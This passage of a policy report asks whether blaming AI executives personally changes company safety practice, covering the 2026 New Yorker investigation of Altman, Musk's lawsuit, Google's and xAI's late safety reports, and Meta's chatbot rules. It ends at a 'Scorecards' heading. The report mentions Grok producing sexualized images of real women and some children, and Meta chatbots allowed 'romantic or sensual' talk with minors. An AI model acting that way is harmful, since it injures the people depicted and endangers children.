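| Conflict-of-interest policies and committees of independent directors | 27 October 2025 | Warren and Trahan, 2024, and The OpenAI Files, June 2025 | Ordinary rules for a large company |
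| Legal protection for some safety staff | January 2026 | Right to Warn, June 2024 | Long delay and narrower coverage |

The Files could have influenced only the last two changes, the October rule on safety decisions and the details of the nonprofit's powers. Most of the governance terms had already appeared in the April letter or the May follow-up. OpenAI removed the profit caps that the Files defended. The Files' most distinctive demand was for vetting leaders' integrity, and the closest the October terms come to it is a general promise of "robust" conflict-of-interest policies.

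### Distrust of Altman or the power to block a deal

A supporter of naming executives could still argue that accusations against Altman made the attorneys general less willing to take OpenAI's word. Many of those accusations were public before May 2025. The board had questioned his candor in 2023, Vox had published his signature in 2024, and Markov had accused him of lying 24 days before OpenAI changed its plan. Some of the October terms also suggest that the officials doubted management. Kolter, for example, has the right to attend every meeting of the commercial board and to receive all the information its members get, including on safety.

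But those terms would make as much sense under any other chief executive. Officials who mainly distrusted Altman might have required him to sell his investments in OpenAI's business partners, stay out of certain decisions or give up any claim to shares. California's memorandum contains none of these conditions, and Kolter is the only OpenAI leader named in its terms. Bonta's office also states that it is relying on what OpenAI told it and knows of no facts to the contrary. This clause is weak evidence that Bonta trusted Altman and no evidence that he distrusted him, because lawyers often include one so that they can reopen a deal if the other side has misled them.

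The explanation based on legal power fits the record better. Jennings acted because a charity in her state planned to give up control of a very valuable business, and she would have had to examine that plan no matter who ran OpenAI. The company could ignore the Files with little consequence, but it had to respond to two officials because it needed their approval before the end of the year.

Outside critics may still have helped by giving those officials better arguments. The clearest sign is that the rule in the certificate of incorporation closely resembles the organizers' suggestion. Jennings and Bonta had lawyers and financial advisers who could have thought of the rule themselves, but the organizers had publicly made their specific suggestion five months earlier, in a document that blamed no individual.

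Naming Altman probably helped the critics most by letting them cite his promises. In testimony to Congress, OpenAI's chief executive had listed safeguards he called important, and the attorneys general could hold the company to them without deciding whether he was honest. Even so, the final terms omit two of those safeguards, the profit caps and the nonprofit's ownership of AGI.

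## Press and courtroom attacks on Sam Altman's honesty in 2026

In April and May 2026, Altman faced a long magazine investigation and then a federal trial. His accusers in both argued mainly that he is dishonest, citing particular safety decisions as examples. Critics have rarely blamed one AI executive's character so heavily, so these weeks are a good test of whether such blame changes what a company does about safety.

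### The New Yorker investigation

On 6 April, The New Yorker published *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?* by Ronan Farrow, known for his 2017 reporting on Harvey Weinstein, and staff writer Andrew Marantz. They worked on it for about a year and spoke with Altman and more than a hundred people close to him, according to *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, a WNYC Studios radio conversation between the two and their editor, David Remnick.

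Farrow and Marantz also drew on two sets of internal documents. Ilya Sutskever had assembled about seventy pages of Slack messages for his fellow directors before they dismissed Altman in 2023. Dario Amodei had kept notes on his dealings with Altman before leaving OpenAI in 2020 to found Anthropic. In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger thezvi quotes the article's conclusion that neither collection "contains a smoking gun". Both record many small alleged deceptions, such as offering the same job to two people, each of which a reader might dismiss on its own. Sutskever had concluded that such behavior "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI".

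This is a character claim, but several of the episodes concern safety, and some of those would support a narrower claim about a decision.

The best-documented accusation is about computing power. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new "superalignment" team, which was to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told the reporters that it got between 1 and 2 percent. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. When Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing because the promise had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for profitable work.

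In 2024, Warren and Trahan had treated the release in India as OpenAI's lapse. Farrow and Marantz connected it to Altman himself, reporting that he briefed the board for many hours without mentioning that Microsoft had gone ahead with the release before completing a required safety review. The director Tasha McCauley learned of it when an employee stopped her on her way out of the meeting.

Amodei's notes contain a more personal accusation. During talks over Microsoft's investment, he had asked Altman above all to preserve OpenAI's promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safer project that was close to AGI. Altman agreed. Amodei then found that the contract let Microsoft block any merger, which he thought made the promise worthless. Amodei said that Altman denied the provision existed, and that he had to read it aloud to Altman from the contract and get a colleague to confirm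 it. Altman told the reporters he did not remember this, and he gave similar answers about several other episodes. Those answers neither confirm nor refute what his accusers said.

The article also reported that OpenAI had dissolved the superalignment team and a later team that studied readiness for AGI, and had stopped listing safety among its most significant activities in its tax filings. When the reporters asked to meet researchers working on existential safety, the prevention of disasters that could end humanity, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." An employee who posts as roon publicly objected that his team, which works on alignment, still exists and is one of the company's largest research programs. thezvi, a severe critic of OpenAI, accepted that it does a good deal of such work but doubted that this would be enough for much more capable systems.

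thezvi thought the article mostly fair, though he found that it sometimes framed events to look suspicious. The reporters rejected some of what people told them. Farrow said on the radio program that he had spent months on lurid rumors about Altman's private life, which Altman's rivals were pushing hard, and had found no evidence for them. He thought the rumors made the well-supported criticism harder to see.

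### Musk's case against Altman

Musk's November 2024 complaint contained 26 claims. On 24 April 2026, three days before jury selection, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let him drop his fraud claims and go to trial on the remaining two, Fortune (2026) reported. Those two claims were that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had breached the nonprofit's charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. Musk had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years and said they had turned it into a moneymaking business behind his back, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

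Musk wanted the court to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board and both men from their posts at the company. He also wanted them and Microsoft to give up tens of billions of dollars in "ill-gotten gains", according to Michigan Public's *As trial against OpenAI begins, Elon Musk seeks Sam Altman's ouster* (2026). In a 7 April filing, he had asked that Altman's equity go to OpenAI's nonprofit and said he sought no remedy for his own benefit, according to Law360's *Musk Wants Altman Out, Not To Boost 'Himself Personally'* (2026).

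Musk's lawyers kept questioning Altman's honesty after the fraud claims were no longer part of the case. Reuters reported in The Standard that Steven Molo, while cross-examining Altman, cited eight witnesses, including Musk, who said Altman had misled or lied to others. In a video deposition, a lawyer asked Murati whether she had thought Altman was honest by the autumn of 2023. After a long pause, she answered, "Not always." She said he had undermined her work and set executives against one another. Sutskever testified that he had spent more than a year collecting examples of Altman's failings as a leader.

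The court also released a September 2022 memo from Murati to Altman. She complained that constant panic about projects and people created "chaos and churn", and that the company talked about focus but in practice did everything, and fast. A chief executive could act on much of this criticism without a change in character.

Altman testified, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, said that in all their direct dealings "he's been honest with me". Other documents showed that Altman held stakes worth billions of dollars in companies that worked with OpenAI, a subject Warren and Trahan had asked about in 2024. Altman said he generally stayed out of decisions where his interests might conflict. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, testified that Altman had been forthright and had sent a note listing his conflicts before the board updated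 its policy.

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had missed the three-year deadline to sue. Their role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding. She said there was so much evidence for it that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Fortune, 2026). Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, 2026).

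OpenAI won without the jurors or the judge deciding whether it had broken its promises or whether Altman had lied. Molo had told the jurors in his closing argument, "If you don't believe him, they cannot win," but they didn't have to say whether they believed him. The verdict is therefore not proof of Altman's honesty, and critics can't cite the testimony as a finding against him.

### An accuser with a competing company

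Musk owned a competitor, xAI, throughout the trial. If he had won, OpenAI would have lost its two leaders and its commercial structure just as it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Musk promised to take no money for himself, but xAI would still have gained from a weaker OpenAI. OpenAI accused him of suing to slow a competitor, as The Spokesman-Review reported, and its lead lawyer told reporters that Musk's team had resorted to "character assassination".

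OpenAI also raised an unclean-hands defense, arguing that Musk had tried to hire away its staff for a rival business. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jurors never reached that defense. Farrow had told Remnick that intermediaries, some of them paid by Musk, were circulating dossiers against Altman.

Anyone who preferred not to believe the witnesses could therefore dismiss the trial as a fight between two billionaires. Musk's role also made it harder for OpenAI to act, because if directors had disciplined Altman in April or May, they would have given an argument to the man who was suing them. In the toy model, this raises *d*, the penalty for seeming to give in.

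Musk's motives cannot explain the most damaging documents, though. Murati wrote her memo in 2022 and Sutskever compiled his in 2023, when both were senior executives at OpenAI with no competing company to promote. Amodei's notes on the Microsoft contract also date from his time at OpenAI. All three now run other AI businesses, so their later statements call for caution. The same caution applies to Achiam and Taylor, who defended Altman while holding positions at OpenAI. thezvi, who thinks Altman lies often, still found his account of the falling-out with Musk more accurate than Musk's.

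### What OpenAI and Altman did afterwards

| What followed | Date | Level on the response scale | Link to the criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces a Safety Fellowship | 6 April | 0 | Timing only |
| Altman publishes a reply | 10 April | 1 | He refers to the article |
| Directors mention a possible new investigation | Reported on 6 April | 0 | They cite doubts about the previous one |
| Altman keeps his job | Still in post in late October | None, because it is not a change in conduct | None needed |
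| OpenAI's stock listing comes later than some expected | Not yet held on 18 May | None, because it does not address safety | Timing only |

OpenAI (2026) announced the fellowship as a pilot for outside researchers, running from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows receive a stipend, computing support and mentors, and must produce something substantial, such as a paper or dataset. They do not get access to OpenAI's internal systems.

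OpenAI announced the fellowship on social media at 12:12 p.m., hours after the New Yorker article came out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). Farrow publicly pointed out the timing. But the announcement does not mention the article, and a program with fixed dates, office space in Berkeley and an application form must have taken longer than a morning to arrange. OpenAI could still have picked the day, because it knew the article was coming from the reporters' fact-checking with Altman. It also released a set of economic policy proposals that Monday, as Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) noted. OpenAI makes announcements so often that some will fall on the day of a damaging story by chance.

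Even if the article prompted the fellowship, the fellowship would still be at level 0 as an answer to the complaint about OpenAI's own safety teams, because outsiders without access to internal systems cannot do the work of a team the company dissolved. It would score higher if critics had asked OpenAI to fund independent research, since anyone can check whether the fellows publish.

Altman replied on his blog that Friday, hours after an attack on his home, so he was not responding only to the article. In the post, which TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes at length, he called himself "conflict-averse", said he had handled himself badly in the 2023 conflict with the board, and apologized to people he had hurt. He later said on X that he regretted some of his wording about the article. The passages TheWrap quotes do not address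 the superalignment team's computing power or the release in India.

He also wrote that the democratic process must remain more powerful than companies. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* contrasted this with OpenAI's lobbying, which included opposing a California safety bill and, most recently, backing an Illinois bill that would limit its liability for serious harm. OpenAI could respond to this criticism concretely and quickly by withdrawing its support for the Illinois bill.

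Later that month Altman apologized for a specific failure. The headline of Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026) refers to OpenAI's failure to warn the police about a mass shooter. An apology is only level 1, but the town's residents could at least say what OpenAI should have done and check whether it had changed its rules for contacting the police.

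Some unnamed directors told The New Yorker that doubts about the inquiry into Altman's 2023 dismissal could create "a need for another investigation". It is unclear whether the board opened one, and the remark itself is not a change in policy.

The stock listing is harder still to connect with the criticism. On 14 April, the Lawfare podcast *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) discussed an offering that, according to the program's notes, was expected "in the coming weeks". OpenAI had still not gone public when the jury returned its verdict five weeks later. The most obvious obstacle was the lawsuit, which put about $150 billion and the company's leadership at risk. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, also doubted that the company was ready. *OpenAI’s Never-Ending Soap Opera* (Peers) recounts that The Information reported her doubts the day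 before The New Yorker published its article, so the article did not cause them.

The accusations could still cost OpenAI money. James Rubinowitz, a trial lawyer, told Reuters that institutional investors would do their own "credibility analysis" of Altman before buying shares. That gives the company a reason to improve its governance, but also to present Altman as favorably as possible until the shares are sold.

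### Why Altman kept his job

The NonZero Newsletter noted that a Wall Street Journal article about Altman's financial conflicts appeared within days of The New Yorker's article. In May, the House Oversight Committee told him it was investigating such conflicts. Ynet was still calling him OpenAI's chief executive on 29 October, more than six months after The New Yorker's article.

Altman's accusers could not dismiss him themselves. Musk needed a court to do it, and because Musk had missed the deadline, the court had no reason to consider a remedy. OpenAI's directors could have acted without a court, but much of what they heard in 2026 was familiar, and they knew what had happened to the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023.

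Marantz said that while the article was in production, he and Farrow kept having to raise the figure for OpenAI's latest funding round, which reached about $122 billion. The investors knew that an earlier board had removed Altman years before for a lack of candor. But they committed the money before the article appeared, so the funding does not show that they dismissed its evidence.

Employees have had more influence over Altman. According to The New Yorker, OpenAI's executives once discussed a plan to make world powers, possibly including Russia and China, compete to fund or obtain its technology. Brockman says he was not serious, and OpenAI describes it as one of many ideas. Several employees talked about quitting, and the executives dropped the plan. Page Hedley, then a policy adviser there, thought Altman always cared more about losing staff than about the danger of a war between great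 powers.

That threat came from people he needed and concerned one plan, which he could abandon. By 2026 many of the employees most likely to make such a threat over safety had left. The Next Web found that most of the people closely associated with safety oversight at OpenAI had left or moved into loosely defined roles. Their departures gave the press and the court witnesses, but removed much of the pressure inside the company.

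Even people who accept the evidence disagree about what it means. Farrow told Remnick that some critics consider Altman sociopathic and a danger to humanity, while others see only bad management. Farrow leaned toward a milder view, that Altman is a people pleaser who tells each group what it wants to hear and is beginning to reckon with the consequences. A board member who agreed with Farrow might reasonably coach Altman or watch him more closely rather than fire him.

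Removing Altman might not have made OpenAI safer either. Farrow suggested that the real story isn't just about one executive, according to Katie Couric Media's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman and the Fight Over AI’s Future*. He told Remnick there was a fair argument that the leading companies are in "something of a race to the bottom" on safety.

### What a company can do about a charge of bad character

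The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 pressed him on a call to admit a pattern of deception. According to people on the call, he answered, "I can't change my personality." He told The New Yorker that he did not recall saying this. The remark describes the difficulty well whether or not he made it, because even a sincere effort to become more trustworthy would take years to convince anyone.

The toy model shows why more personal criticism may achieve little. Suppose that the attacks of spring 2026 did Altman 20 units of harm, up from 7 in the earlier example, but that no reform open to him would have removed more than 2 of them. Changing course would also spare him his 4-unit share of the harm to the company, for a total of at most 6, which is still less than the 10 he gains by carrying on.

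Several of the episodes behind the charge do point to something OpenAI could change:

| Accusation | Reply | A change that outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| The superalignment team got 1 to 2 percent of computing power, not the promised 20 | OpenAI disputes that it kept better hardware for profitable work | Publish the share that safety research receives each year |
| Altman did not tell the board about the release in India | He had no reported answer to this point | Record every skipped safety review and notify the board |
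| His investments conflict with his job | He says he generally stays out of such decisions | Publish his holdings and the decisions he stayed out of |
| He lies habitually | He says he is honest and trustworthy | None |

Neither Farrow and Marantz nor Musk campaigned for the first three changes. Reporters don't usually make demands, and Musk's demands concerned who ran OpenAI, who owned it and who had profited from it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus came closer to a workable proposal in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*. He asked whether readers would want Altman to decide alone whether to release a model that could enable a massive cyberattack or a biological weapon, and suggested outside review of his decisions. OpenAI can adopt outside review without settling whether Altman is a liar. The safety committee can already halt a release, which provides part of this remedy, although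 the committee belongs to OpenAI's own nonprofit.

OpenAI could also address one complaint about honesty directly by publishing a full written account of the inquiry that followed Altman's return in 2023. The inquiry produced no public report, and many current and former employees told The New Yorker that this had shocked them. Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his reinstatement had received an oral briefing on the inquiry. A person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie". A written account would let readers see what the investigators had examined and what they had left out. It would not prove who had received the briefing, but the directors could say whether they had.

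## Missing safety documents and chatbot harms at Google, xAI and Meta

Critics also accused Google, xAI and Meta of safety lapses in 2025 and 2026, but they blamed the companies' leaders to very different degrees. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind received a courteous letter about a late safety report. Elon Musk's name was in the headline when xAI released a model with no safety report. If blaming leaders personally works, we would expect xAI to have responded sooner than Google or done more.

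### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without publishing anything about its safety tests. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that the release was "experimental". She said that Google had already tested the model and would publish a model card at the full launch. TIME pointed out that Google had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users days before she spoke.

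Early criticism focused on Google as a company. On 9 April Fortune (2025) reported that Google appeared to have broken its White House promise to publish reports on its most powerful new models. The model card came out a week later, 22 days after the model's release. It was six or eight pages long by different counts, with only a short section on safety. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document concluding that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), a longer technical report followed in late June.

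Doshi had promised a card before Fortune's article appeared, so the press coverage at most sped up its release. Google told Fortune that it would publish a fuller report only "once per model family". Kevin Bankston, an expert on AI governance, worried that this would leave out versions adapted for work such as coding, which can behave quite differently from the original.

Whether Google broke a promise depends on which promise is meant. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to report publicly on their models' abilities and risks but set no deadline, so Google could argue that three weeks was soon enough. A short delay might also give testers time to write a better report. But millions of people used the model without knowing what the tests had found, and outsiders could not confirm that Google had finished testing before the release.

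The signatories also agreed to explain how outsiders, including governments, take part in testing. On 9 April, Fortune asked Google whether the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) had tested the model, but Google did not answer. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* treats this silence as an explicit violation and the late report as a violation only in spirit.

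### The protest and the letter to Hassabis

On 30 June PauseAI held what it called its biggest protest yet, outside Google DeepMind's London office. The protesters staged a mock trial on the doorstep, as Loubser reported in *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) sets out three demands, all addressed to the company:

- count a model as deployed once the public can use it
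- publish a timetable for safety reports on all future models
- say which government agencies and independent groups are testing each model, and exactly when

The group repeated these demands in PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), dated 29 August. Its website lists 63 signatories from the UK's parliaments and assemblies, although press reports put the number at 60. Volunteers had emailed their representatives asking them to sign.

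The letter is addressed to Demis Hassabis ("Dear Sir Demis"), but the signatories accuse Google DeepMind, not him, of failing to honor its commitments. When they write "you released Gemini 2.5 Pro", "you" means Google. In the only sentence about Hassabis himself, they cite his prediction that artificial general intelligence may arrive within five years. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because of its proximity, but that it was also concerned about apparent violations by other companies.

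A Google DeepMind spokesperson rejected the charge the same day, saying that the company was fulfilling its public commitments. But Google also told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the AI Security Institute and outside experts, including the testing firms Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It had withheld this information from Fortune 142 days earlier. The disclosure partly met the third demand, though only for one model. It was also awkward, because Google said the institute had received the model only after the public release.

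The sequence of events is some evidence that addressing a complaint to a named leader helps. PauseAI had made the same demands of Google in June, and Google had apparently not named its testers in the 60 days that followed. In August, however, PauseAI also had the support of dozens of politicians, and a TIME reporter was asking Google for comment. Either would have made it harder for Google to stay silent, whoever the letter was addressed to. Hassabis does not appear to have replied personally.

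### What Google changed

Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. It released the model on 18 November 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout*), and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* gives the same date for the model's card. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) also gave much more detail than the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card. For instance, the model solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges in an older set but none of 13 in a newer one. This performance triggered an early warning but did not reach the threshold at which Google expects a heightened risk of severe harm.

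thezvi welcomed the improvement but complained that Google had not named its outside testers. The report calls them "third party evaluator(s)". Google could have been more open, since Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists at least nine organizations that tested another developer's model and what most of them examined. Google filled part of the gap on 11 December, when Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the testers of Gemini 3.

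Publishing a model card on release day counts as level 3 on the response scale, a change in practice that outsiders can check. The letter may have contributed, but the European Union's duties for advanced models had taken effect that August, and Google had good reason to avoid more bad press like that spring's.

Google soon appeared to depart from its new practice. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes an early 2026 update to Deep Think, a version of Gemini. Google said that its tests of an earlier model still applied. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate card, which suggested that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, users had an unannounced model for seven days. Google said that additional tests had confirmed it was safe to launch. Even if that is true, the public had to wait for the card,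 so Google's improvement falls short of level 4, which requires a change to survive commercial pressure.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, partly meets PauseAI's first demand. It defines an external deployment as a release to anyone outside Google, which would cover an "experimental" model open to the public. But the definition determines when Google must assess a model's risks, not when it must publish the results. The framework also has no timetable for public reports, which was PauseAI's second demand. California's release-day rule has largely provided one since January 2026.

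The company's latest flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, shows why the definition matters. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September, and Google first offered it to a select group of cybersecurity defenders (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). By Google's definition, that access was already an external deployment. The current model card and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) both date from 13 October. PauseAI had asked only about models that the public can use, so the gap between the defenders' access and these documents would not break its proposed rule. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

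### xAI's framework and the missing Grok 4 report

xAI was late with its safety framework before it was late with a model card. When the Seoul signatories' frameworks fell due in February 2025, xAI published only an eight-page draft. Model Republic found that it consisted largely of placeholders. xAI had given itself three months to finish, and the Midas Project pointed out in May that the deadline had passed, according to a TechCrunch article quoted in 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*. The Midas Project (2025) had already faulted xAI in February, along with Meta and the French company Mistral, and had blamed the companies instead of their leaders.

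xAI (2025) dated the fuller version 20 August, a little over three months after the missed deadline. It describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize" to manage risk, which commits xAI to less than "will" would have done.

Meanwhile, xAI had released Grok 4 on 9 July without a system card. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized xAI for this, and reporters made the story more personal. The headline of Nolan's *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025) attributes the release to Musk and mentions his warning that AI is more "dangerous than nukes". Read literally, the headline is a decision claim, and a fairly safe one because Musk runs xAI and had promoted the model himself.

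xAI's card for Grok 4 carries the same date as the August framework, 42 days after the release and 34 days after Nolan's article. TIME still reported on 29 August that xAI had published no safety report, so the card may have come out later than its date suggests. On either account, xAI took about twice as long as Google, even though critics had named its leader and Google's critics had not yet addressed theirs. The difference may have little to do with Musk's attitude to blame. Google had published model cards for years, while xAI was a young company with a less developed safety process.

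There is clearer evidence of the law's influence. xAI (2025) revised its framework on 30 December, two days before California's law took effect, and stated that the new version complied with the law. The company issued another version, effective 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026). xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, assesses malicious use, loss of control, weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and follows the framework for the last three. Critics of Musk had wanted documents like these, but xAI was probably responding to the law, since its framework cites it.

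### Sexualized images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of Musk's social network X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or less. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. Critics blamed Musk as well as his companies, partly because he had joked about the trend as it spread. On 3 January 2026 he wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, which put the responsibility on users without changing Grok.

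Regulators were acting at the same time. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. On 9 January X restricted Grok's image tools on its platform to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office objected that X had turned an unlawful feature into a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January.

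California Attorney General Bonta announced an investigation on 14 January. The same day, X said it had stopped Grok's account on the network from producing images that put real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Reporters could still get such images from Grok in later tests, so the change only partly reached level 3. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January.

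The timing suggests that pressure from regulators influenced X more than personal criticism of Musk did. People had been denouncing Musk for days before X imposed its first restriction, on the day Ofcom's deadline expired. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to block its service. Three American senators also asked the heads of Apple and Google, whom Musk could not overrule, to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Naming Musk may have helped keep the story in the news, which gave officials more reason to hurry, but no public evidence separates that effect from the effect of outrage at the images.

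Before xAI's parent company, SpaceX, sold shares to the public, several nonprofits later argued in a letter that xAI's poor safety record could complicate how investors viewed the combined company, WIRED reported. SpaceX still went ahead with the offering. Guidelight AI Standards, a new group, helped write the letter. Its co-founder Page Hedley had helped organize the letter to the attorneys general about OpenAI.

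### Meta's chatbot rules for minors

On 14 August 2025 Reuters published details of an internal Meta document on what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. A spokesperson called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with company policy. Meta had therefore changed its written rules, a level 2 response, before the public knew about them or anyone could blame Mark Zuckerberg.

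Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, wrote to Zuckerberg the next day to announce an investigation. He asked for every draft of the rules and the names of the people responsible for them. Though addressed to Zuckerberg, the letter mostly concerned what Meta had approved. Asking for names is sensible when responsibility is spread across many people, and Reuters had reported that legal, policy and engineering staff all signed off on the document. On 25 August, 44 attorneys general wrote to about a dozen AI companies, citing Meta as a leading example, and warned that they would be held accountable if they knowingly harmed children.

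Four days later Meta said it was training its chatbots not to talk with teenagers about self-harm, suicide, disordered eating or romance, and that it would limit which AI characters teenagers could use. In January 2026, shortly before a trial in New Mexico over child safety on its platforms, it suspended teenagers' access to those characters altogether while it built a new version. Outsiders can check the suspension by opening a teenager's account, so it reaches level 3.

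Meta retreated quickly even though Zuckerberg controls its shareholder votes. The rules would have been very hard to defend in public, and a company of Meta's size loses little by dropping them. Hawley's letter might have added to the pressure, but it came after the first change and only ten days before the letter from the attorneys general, who can sue.

Critics seldom blamed Zuckerberg for Meta's technical safety reports, which makes them a useful comparison. Nolan reported that Meta's model card for Llama 4, in the spring of 2025, was about as thin as Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro and drew similar complaints from safety researchers. Meta now has an Advanced AI Scaling Framework and publishes safety documents for its newer Muse Spark model. Samadi, in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, groups those documents with recent ones that set out thresholds, scorecards and external evaluations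 much more explicitly than earlier reports did. Meta improved its documents without a prominent campaign against Zuckerberg over them, and the obvious explanation is again the law.

### The hunger strikes of September 2025

In early September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. He had written to Dario Amodei to request a meeting and ask him to stop developing more powerful AI. A few days later Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London. They asked Hassabis to state publicly that his company would stop developing frontier models if the other leading companies agreed to do the same.

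The demand on Amodei was much harder to meet than the one on Hassabis. Amodei could have met Reichstadter in an afternoon, but stopping development would have ended Anthropic's business as it then was. Hassabis only had to make a conditional promise, which would have required nothing of him unless all his competitors joined in.

Amodei did not reply publicly. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told reporters that safety had always been a priority but did not address the request. Trazzi stopped after about a week for medical reasons, Sheremet after 16 days and Reichstadter after 30.

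In January 2026 an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in Davos asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed to one, and he said he thought so. That is close to what Trazzi and Sheremet had wanted, but he was answering an interviewer more than four months later, did not commit Google to anything, and had already said he would prefer slower progress. The strikers may have made the question more likely to come up. His answer counts as a statement (level 1).

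These were the most personal appeals to either man, and the least effective. They are weak evidence of whether naming a leader can get a missing report published, because ending a company's main work is a much bigger concession than publishing a document it has probably half written already. A hunger strike may also make a chief executive more reluctant to appear to give in, since agreeing to one striker's demand means he has to expect others.

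### Comparing the cases

The table counts days from the first prominent criticism or request listed.

| Lapse | Target | Demand | Days to response | Level | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card | Company | Publish a safety report | 7 | 3 | Google had already promised a card |
| Google does not say who tested the model | Company, in a letter to Hassabis | Name testers, define deployment, set a timetable | 0 for some testers' names; no timetable | 3 in part | TIME's questions and dozens of politicians |
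| xAI misses its framework deadline | Company | Publish the final version | About 100 | 2 | European rules |
| xAI releases Grok 4 without a card | Company and Musk | Publish a safety report | 34 or more | 3 | European rules, criticism from competitors' staff |
| Grok makes sexualized images of real people | Companies and Musk | Stop the images | 4 for a first limit, 9 for a broader one | 3 in part | Ofcom, California, national bans |
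| Meta's rules allow romantic chats with children | Company, in a letter to Zuckerberg | Explain the rules and protect minors | Rules changed before publication; new training after 15 | 2, then 3 | Senate inquiry, 44 attorneys general |
| Anthropic keeps building more powerful AI | Amodei | Stop, and meet the striker | No reply | 0 | Few |
| Google DeepMind keeps building more powerful AI | Hassabis | Promise a conditional halt | More than 120 for Hassabis's answer | 1 | Few |

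Companies did not respond faster when critics put more of the blame on their leaders. Google published its first model card within a week of criticism that mentioned no executive, while xAI took at least a month to respond after a headline about Musk. The quickest response to criticism of Musk came when a regulator had set a deadline. The two hunger strikes, which had a named target but almost no other pressure behind them, achieved the least.

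A supporter of naming executives could fairly object that some demands were harder to meet than others. The hunger strikers asked for the most, and Musk may be unusually indifferent to criticism. Without the strikes and Musk, the only cases in the table that targeted an executive would be the letters to Hassabis and Zuckerberg, and both mainly blamed the company. So none of these cases tests a serious personal accusation against an executive who could easily fix the problem and had no regulator to worry about.

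Company-wide grades show no pattern either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) again puts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind ahead of the other developers graded. Altman has faced years of attacks on his character and Hassabis has mostly received letters, yet both of their companies are in the top three, while Musk's xAI is not.

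## Campaigns that blame the company, the industry or nobody

The Future of Life Institute's grades are one way to criticize AI companies without accusing the people who run them. Critics can also condemn a single company, sue it, or ask the whole industry to change without accusing anyone. None of these requires the critic to prove who made a decision, which is often the hardest part of blaming an executive. A complaint against a company also remains valid if its chief executive leaves.

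### Scorecards

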